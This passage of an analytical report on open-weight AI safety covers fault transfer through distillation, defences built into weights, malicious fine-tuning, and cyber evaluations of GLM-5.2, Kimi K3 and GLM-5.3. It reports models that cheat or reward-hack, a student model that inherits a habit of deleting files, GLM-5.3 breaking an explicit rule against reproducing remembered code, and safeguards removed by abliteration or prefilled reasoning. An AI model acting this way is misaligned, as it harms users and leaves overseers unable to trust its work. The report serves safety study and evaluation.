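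Late discoveries about an old model matter less when better models are already available. The commenter granted that DeepSeek-R1, which was open-weight and cheaper to run, had made a reasoning version of Llama-3-405B largely pointless. An old model would matter more if developers stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models, because it might then be the best one that people could improve privately.

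### How a flawed run reaches other models

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, so it keeps the parent's faults unless the new training happens to change them. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, one flaw can make all those applications fail in related ways. A closed model's flaws also affect all its customers, but the developer can replace the model for all of them.

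A fault can also pass through distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns from the output of an existing one, the teacher. Developers usually filter this output, but that may not be enough. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with a model that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. A student trained only on the episodes in which that model did not cheat still became misaligned.

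In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait. They had a model that prefers owls write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could spread in the same way. The effect occurred only when both models shared a base model, which is common among open-weight models because so many are built from the same few base models. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear and that they tested only simple traits, such as a favourite animal.

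In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model to habitually delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for tasks that required no deletion. They discarded every plan that mentioned deleting anything and trained a second copy of Llama on the rest. Given an ambiguous task, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the second copy chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama model.

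Some of this came from the style of the plans, which were short and went straight to a single action. A student that copies this style has less chance to find a harmless alternative. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a control student on plans from a teacher that had learned reversible actions in the same format. They also ran a test in which agents could investigate before acting and their actions changed simulated files and accounts.

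| Model in the second test | Destructive action first | Episodes in which something was destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher that used reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher that deleted | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The gap between the two students is good evidence that the habit itself passed from teacher to student. But its strength varied a lot. In the first test, three training runs that differed only in random seed gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The students also mostly obeyed when the prompt forbade destruction. When the researchers trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students didn't inherit the habit, though that teacher had learned it less thoroughly.

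Askin and colleagues tested a form of distillation in which the student model writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them, token by token. The student never trains on the teacher's text, so there is no teacher text to filter. Misalignment still transferred, and more strongly than when the student imitated the teacher's answers. Changing the training questions changed how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined which kinds of task showed it most.

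It is uncertain how much of this happens in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that preferences transferred only when they trained the student with LoRA, and not when they trained all of its weights. LoRA uses fewer computing resources, leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The transfer also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

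Dang and colleagues and Askin and colleagues both used LoRA, so their effects might also shrink when all the weights are trained. But Nief and colleagues studied harmless preferences, such as favourite animals and trees, and didn't test whether misalignment disappears too. Many people who adapt open-weight models use LoRA because it is cheap, but a company that distils a large model may well train all the weights.

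Faults can spread through distillation even when a model's weights are closed, because outsiders can train on its answers, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with a Google model. With open weights, they can also start from the same base model as the teacher and use the teacher's exact probabilities for each token.

Inherited faults may be easier to repair than to detect. Askin and colleagues brought misalignment close to zero in most cases by training the model on good examples, even when the examples came from an unrelated kind of task. Someone who adapts a model and suspects a fault can therefore try to repair it without the original developer. No one appears to have traced a fault from a real rushed run through the models built on it, so how long such a fault persists is unknown.

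### Defences built into the weights

A lasting defence has to be part of the weights. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it, or try to train the model so that its safeguards are hard to undo.

#### Filtering the training data

The best-known result for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then did little better than chance on questions about the subject and kept their general abilities. They still did much worse than unfiltered models after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an introduction for policymakers, summarizes the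 result.

Filtering's main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood both further training and supplied documents. Casper and colleagues add that the filter removed many harmless documents, and that OpenAI researchers found filtering ineffective when they tried it on gpt-oss. A developer may not learn that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then has to choose between starting again and releasing the model anyway.

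Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science. Casper and colleagues report that it works less well on tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether a developer can filter out knowledge of how to attack computers and keep what a defender needs. Reward hacking is a tendency that a model can acquire in reinforcement learning, long after the filtering. Useful knowledge of programming makes it possible, so even a perfect filter for biological weapons would not prevent it.

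Developers can also add material to the pretraining data. The same introduction describes an experiment in which adding text about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment from 45% to 9%, and part of the benefit persisted through later training. This looks promising for reducing faults, but Jose and Stastny's invented documents failed to protect Llama once it had learned to cheat, so the benefit may not survive a reinforcement-learning run with bad graders.

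#### Making safeguards hard to remove

Tamper-resistant training has a worse record. Casper and colleagues write that the developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of model, even the best withstand only several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues included five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct among their 21 models. The best of these, TAR, reduced the worst harmfulness score by only 0.12. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. The researchers then themselves applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

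Some defences did better against weak attacks. A method called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack was brief training with very little harmful data. Another method, CRL, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, with almost no loss of ability. These methods may therefore be more useful for keeping ordinary users from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards than for stopping a determined attacker.

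Even a much stronger defence might only make an attack more expensive. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of several thousand training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If filtering has removed the knowledge, an attacker also has to find good training material, but nobody knows how hard that would be.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Three concern training data, three concern tamper-resistant training, and four concern testing models that have been deliberately altered. Three more concern partial release, such as keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's servers, and the last three concern tracing models after release.

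A developer who discovers a fault in a released model can't simply warn everyone affected, because the models derived from it are hard to trace. Working out the ancestry of the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and these methods don't handle models made by distillation or by merging several parents. A developer can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make it undetectable.

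Casper and colleagues also read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025. Six mentioned removing unsafe data, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberate alterations to the model, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace the model. Developers may have done more than they documented, but outsiders can't rely on undocumented work.

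Most of the 16 problems Casper and colleagues list are about misuse: keeping dangerous knowledge out of models, stopping people from removing safeguards, and measuring what happens when they do. Faults learned in reinforcement learning get much less attention. The list leaves out withdrawing and replacing a hazardous model, which Casper and colleagues class as a nontechnical measure, so none of the problems is about getting a fix to copies already in use.

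## How open-weight models are tested before and after release

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to find the dangers of an open-weight model before release. Most published tests measure how much a model could help someone attack computers or make a biological weapon. Very few cover the behaviors that a careless reinforcement-learning run can cause.

### Why testing the shipped model falls short

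Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated possible harm by counting how often the finished model refuses unsafe requests. But attackers can train refusals away with little compute, so the count measures the behavior of a version that a determined attacker won't use.

Refusals also hide what a model can do. On one set of questions about biological threats, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than human experts, who get about 20%.

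In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous ability between the safeguarded model and an altered copy. They measured it in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and found that it widens as models get larger. This makes sense, since a small model has little dangerous ability for refusals to hide. Refusal tests are therefore most misleading for the largest models.

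### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), a study of how dangerous an attacker might make gpt-oss. The paper introduced malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish the weights. The hypothetical attacker had skilled engineers, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

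The researchers started from a nearly finished version of the 120-billion-parameter model. More reinforcement learning brought refusals close to 0% without reducing the model's general abilities. For biology, they then trained the model on a collection of specialist tasks and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. They kept a harder, professional set of challenges for the final test.

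They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with the closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below the "High" level of its safety rules. A model reaches that level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of R1-0528 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most of OpenAI's tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

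The hacking training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. For example, the model misjudged time limits or gave up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching code on a private computer might accept that, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

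Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from existing open-weight models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They admit that their training sets were small and their tools simple, that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and that some margins of error were several points wide. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the scores may understate those models' abilities. This makes the comparison more cautious, because it may overstate the risk that gpt-oss adds.

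The comparison with o3 is a weaker argument because it assumes that OpenAI's fine-tuning got nearly as much out of the weights as anyone could, even with better methods developed in later years. In biology, the fine-tuned model was already about level with o3, so a modest improvement in method could have put it ahead.

The study also gives some context for OpenAI's finding that filtering the training data did not help. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half, which is much milder than the *Deep Ignorance* researchers' attempt to remove a subject almost completely.

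Few developers have followed OpenAI's example, judging by the documentation that Casper and colleagues read. Outside researchers have since removed the refusals from many models, but this is much easier than training a model to be better at dangerous work. The government evaluations of 2026 did not include either kind of modification.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models gave an estimate of its marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Absolute risk is the total danger from the model, regardless of what else is available. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene once the weights were public.

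Each release in a series can have a low marginal risk while the absolute risk grows large. Suppose a test gives every model a danger score from 0 to 100, and experts agree that no model above 50 should be public. The best open-weight model scores 38, and developers treat a release as acceptable if it adds no more than 5 points.

| Release | Score | Added by this release | Within the 5-point rule | Within the limit of 50 |
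|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing best | 38 | – | – | Yes |
| First | 42 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 46 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 49 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | 53 | 4 | Yes | No |

All four developers kept to the rule, but their releases together added 15 points and passed the limit. Each release permanently raised the starting point for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome and recommend considering both kinds of risk.

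An absolute limit becomes less useful after the first model crosses it. Once the model that scores 53 is public, stopping another developer from publishing an equally dangerous one protects almost nobody, so marginal risk is more informative about later models.

The result also depends on which models count as already available. If the baseline includes closed models that people can trick into helping, a new open-weight model seems to add less risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in two leading closed models. But the developers of those models can block a jailbreak once they know about it. An open-weight release that looked harmless next to a badly protected closed model could therefore look worse a month later, when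 its weights can no longer be recalled.

### Three evaluations of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, is the most detailed outside evaluation. CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers. They switched off the outer safeguards of the closed models they tested so that refusals would not lower the scores.

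| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known flaws in browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: 285 difficult hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

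CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The science scores alone might suggest no gap, because all the leading models score near the maximum on GPQA, a public test. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks secret, so no developer can have trained on them.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the network attack, which put it four to seven months behind the frontier. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about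 $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with either Claude model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which got less far.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also estimated that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the leading closed models in hacking and biology. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The estimated hacking gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 is therefore based on an incomplete comparison.

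CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used well-known jailbreaks. It never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build a working attack but mentioned no malicious purpose. The wording of the tasks may explain most of the disagreement with SaferAI's results, in which case GLM-5.2's refusals would stop only attackers who state a malicious purpose.

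All these figures probably understate what an attacker could do. CAISI tested no version with the refusals removed, and calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks this lowered their scores slightly. Neither institute trained the model to be a better attacker, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

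### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a small selection of tests because of the way the model was hosted.

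Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the top US models as 76.2%. The difference was largest at the most dangerous step, running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The best closed models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did it on none.

Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most capable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. The network has no defenders and the testers gave the model a way in, so this result applies to small, badly protected networks. Even so, a year earlier neither o3 nor the altered gpt-oss had got through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints,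 though the comparison is rough because those networks were different.

GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint test and 21.4% in CAISI's own report, so a difference of two or three points between models on this test means little. Kimi K3's eight-point lead is probably real, but it is a modest marginal increase in the terms of the example above. By mid-August, however, Z.ai was reporting 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so the best score of any Chinese model in this series had more than doubled in about two months. Earlier gains had been smaller. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, to be "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1.

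### How far behind open-weight models are

The table compares the government figures with two private estimates. One is Raschka's, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the other for Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | What the tests measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier tests | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
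| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days |

AISI concluded that the gap in hacking had narrowed. The results on short tasks support this, with GLM-5.2 four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind. The results on simulated networks support it less clearly, and AISI gives them less weight because it has few such networks. Barry's later figure suggests that the narrowing did not continue into the autumn, though Epoch AI's score is built differently from AISI's tests.

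A gap also grows every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days by 3 December.

An open-weight model that is only a few months behind the best closed models can also be much less capable. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. After a jump like that, an open-weight model can fail at something the best closed models do routinely, as Kimi K3 did on ExploitBench. AISI says its estimate of the lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump. Knowing that would be more useful to defenders than knowing the lag, because they have until then to fix their systems with the help of the better closed models.

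### Tests that come too late

CAISI (2026) reports completing its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights became publicly available. It published the findings on 17 July, 31 days after the release. Private companies can be quicker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported results from two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, nine days after the release. The firms found GLM-5.2 about level with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Their results were more favourable than CAISI's but came from a narrower set of tests.

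An evaluation done after release still helps defenders learn what to expect, companies decide how far to trust the model, and the next developer measure marginal risk against a more accurate baseline. But no finding made after GLM-5.2's release could have kept the model off people's computers.

The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before the promised date for the weights, so Moonshot AI could in principle have acted on it. But it was the narrowest of the government evaluations, with one public set of hacking tasks, one simulated network and nothing on biology. Early assessments are more limited because only the developer can do malicious fine-tuning before release, unless it shares the weights. After release anyone can do it, but the results can no longer affect the decision to release.

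Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to make time for testing, but several outside assessments took longer. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who published their own assessment for Anthropic on 29 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute published one on 30 October, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

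### Looking for a habit of cheating

A model that learned to cheat in training could pass all the tests described so far. ExploitBench and the biology questions measure ability, and refusal tests measure whether a model will help someone who wants to do harm. A model that cheats can cause trouble even for users who intend no harm. CAISI also tested whether hostile instructions hidden in an email, calendar entry or document could take control of GLM-5.2, and no publicly known attack did. The user intends no harm in that case either, but the harmful instructions come from an outsider rather than from the model.

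Malicious fine-tuning is even less suitable, because it deliberately changes how the model behaves to find the limit of what it can do. A model that cheats and one that doesn't could score the same afterwards.

Cheating can also make a model seem more capable than it is. Wallace and colleagues blocked every website they could find that contained solutions to their hacking challenges, and saw no cheating through the browser. Testers who leave such sites accessible and record only whether the answer was right will count copied solutions as hacking skill.

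Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, came closest to looking for the habit itself. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the experiments. Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and reviewed the records of its work with the help of AI agents. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which the instructions did not forbid. In separate tests, the researchers explicitly prohibited it from writing out code from memory, but it repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach the right answer.

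The researchers interpreted this as a form of reward hacking and warned that rewarding such answers in training could teach a model to ignore instructions. The broken rule is good evidence that users can't rely on GLM-5.3 to stay within limits, but weaker evidence that it learned a habit from rewards. A model may not be able to tell code it remembers from code it has worked out, and in that case it could not have followed the rule. Pogorelec gives no rate for the violations and doesn't compare GLM-5.3 with another model under the same prohibition.

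Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more post-training, and running Irregular's test on both models would help show whether the rule-breaking became more common. The weights of both are public, so anyone with enough hardware could do this. A better version would use a rule that the model can't misunderstand, such as a ban on editing a particular file, and a task that is impossible without breaking that rule. Vaid's experiments with faulty tests already work this way.

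The government institutes could also search the records of their past tests for actions outside the task. But AISI ran each model only ten times on "The Last Ones", which is too few to catch rare behaviour.

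## GLM-5.3, a scaled-up training run released after a delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after it published the weights of GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's own tests, the new model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at building attacks on software, and the company held back the weights for about two weeks because of the risk. Both models have the same base model, and GLM-5.3 only had more post-training, so comparing them gives an unusually direct estimate of what a bigger post-training run can add.

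### More post-training on the same base model

Z.ai wrote in its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters, though eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports 700 billion. About 40 billion parameters are active for each token.

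Z.ai used longer tasks and a wider range of environments than before. Constellation Research quotes the company's blog, which describes a move from coding exercises towards "real units of expert work". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one task in which the model had to find out why a machine-learning program had slowed down, make it faster, and prove that the output was still as good. Long tasks are awkward for a method like GRPO, because the software can't compare a group of attempts until the slowest has finished. Z.ai instead used a method that trains on one attempt at a time, and split the records of long attempts into shorter segments.

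Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding flaws, although the model card calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says that it "developed faster than we expected". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise was how much the model also improved at turning flaws into working attacks.

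### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Z.ai reported results on three security tests. In CyberGym, a model reads a program's source code, finds a flaw and proves it is real by making the program fail. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives points for each step towards running any code the attacker likes. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking in July, also requires a working attack.

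| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (41 tasks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.2 already passed most CyberGym tasks, so GLM-5.3 had little room to improve there. Comparing the odds of success (passes divided by failures) roughly corrects for this. The odds rose 1.6-fold on CyberGym and 3.7-fold on ExploitGym, so the limited room on CyberGym does not fully explain the larger gain on ExploitGym.

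A working attack usually takes several steps, and one failed step can ruin it. If a model gets each step of a five-step attack right 75% of the time, it will complete the attack 24% of the time. A modest improvement to 85% per step nearly doubles the completion rate, to 44%.

GLM-5.3 also improved greatly on long programming tasks unrelated to hacking, rising from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0 and from 19.4 to 42.5 on SWE-Marathon. Much of its gain in exploitation may therefore have come from a better general ability to stay on track during long tasks. If so, a developer who removed every security task from the training would still get some of that gain. Nobody has published a version of the run without those tasks, so how much is unknown.

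### What outside testers measured

Japan's AI Safety Institute first gave GLM-5.3 an average of 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. 日本時事新聞 reports that the testers then read the records and found that the model had never submitted its code for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it passes earlier reasoning back to the model, and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none.

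The second result is close to Z.ai's own result of about 8.7 points. CAISI got about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one. The first result shows that quick evaluations can mislead, because a tester with no time to read the records could have concluded that GLM-5.3 was the less dangerous model.

Anthropic counted only complete attacks, and by that count GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A difference of six could easily be chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never did. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks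 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

ExploitBench has two weaknesses as a measure of danger. It runs V8 alone, without the other protections in a real browser, and it tests publicly known flaws, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. The second weakness is serious because Irregular found that GLM-5.3 often relied on remembered code. But Anthropic also paired the model with a human expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Remembered solutions can't explain that result, although it is a single case and an expert was involved.

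Irregular also ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks on networks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. According to Pogorelec, in those three the model used its first foothold to reach internal services, worked across several machines, and repaired its own scripts when they failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

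### The two-week hold

Z.ai announced its release plan together with the model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks" and that selected security partners would evaluate it first. Z.ai offered the model through subscriptions and its paid service before publishing the weights in late August.

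Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, while those of the full model were still on hold. It used the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, as it had for GLM-5.2. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports that when Anthropic later tested Flash, the model built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The attack used a publicly known flaw, so a browser with current updates should be safe from it.

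Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai meant to use the two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. The safeguards Z.ai named were screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. The company also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Of these measures, only the trained refusals are part of the download. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the public weights.

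Less is known about what the partners tested. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) says that Z.ai worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They reported 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them of at least medium risk. Z.ai published these figures on the day of the announcement, so the work behind them came before the hold. The figures are evidence of how useful the model is to defenders, but they provide little evidence of how well it resists misuse.

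The *GLM-5.3* model card reports 16 tests, all of which measure ability. It describes in detail how Z.ai ran them, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach. It does not include refusal rates, results from malicious fine-tuning, or any account of what the partners found during the hold or what Z.ai changed as a result.

### How long the refusals lasted

Within days of the release, several developers had published versions of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. Anthropic also made one, using abliteration. Its first attempt took about 2,200 processor-hours and cost roughly $4,400. The original model refused more than 90% of harmful requests. The altered one refused 2% to 12%, depending on the set of requests, and lost almost none of its ability.

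The unaltered weights were also easy to misuse. In Anthropic's simulated tests, the model cooperated 64% of the time when the user claimed to be running an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time when the testers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning. The abliterated version cooperated every time. Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", and report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

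The comparison with Claude partly reflects a difference in access. A closed service can stop customers from writing the model's reasoning and never lets them edit the weights, so only the 64% figure compares the two companies' safeguards on similar terms. The simulation measured whether the model was willing to help but ran no code, so an attack it agreed to might still have failed. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its conclusions deserve a careful reading, but the American and Japanese government tests support its findings about the model's ability. GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, which is consistent with Anthropic's conclusions.

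### Attacks and defence since the release

By 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, took this as evidence that the alarm had been excessive. In Blanco's summary of the argument, GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people associated with Mythos, and little had visibly changed. Lambert concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos, the world would probably have coped, with more incidents than before but no sudden leap. Lambert also admitted having much to learn about practical cybersecurity, and expected that finding the true answer would take years.

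Lambert's further point, that public reports attribute most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models, is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could write it because those attackers were using its service. Nobody has such records for a model running on an attacker's own machines, so misuse of open weights would be under-reported even if it were common. Five or six weeks is also a short time for an attack to be carried out, discovered and traced to a model.

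Attackers use open-weight models. The Japanese institute mentions a reported case of an attacker running one on hijacked cloud computers, and Axios cites researchers who found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Neither report names GLM-5.3, which was released after the attack on Taiwan.

The evidence of defensive use is a little more concrete, though much of it comes from Z.ai. Besides the 2,436 reported flaws, it includes the company's service for scanning code with GLM-5.3 and its promise of free audits for selected open-source projects. Guillermo Rauch, head of the web-hosting company Vercel, said its engineers had tested the model as a scanner and expected its low price to make it "a boon for defensive security work". Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in by OpenAI's agents, after safeguards prevented leading US models from helping.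 The best measure of what defenders gained from the delay would be how many of the reported flaws their owners had fixed by the time the weights came out, but that number is unknown.

### Whether the delay was progress

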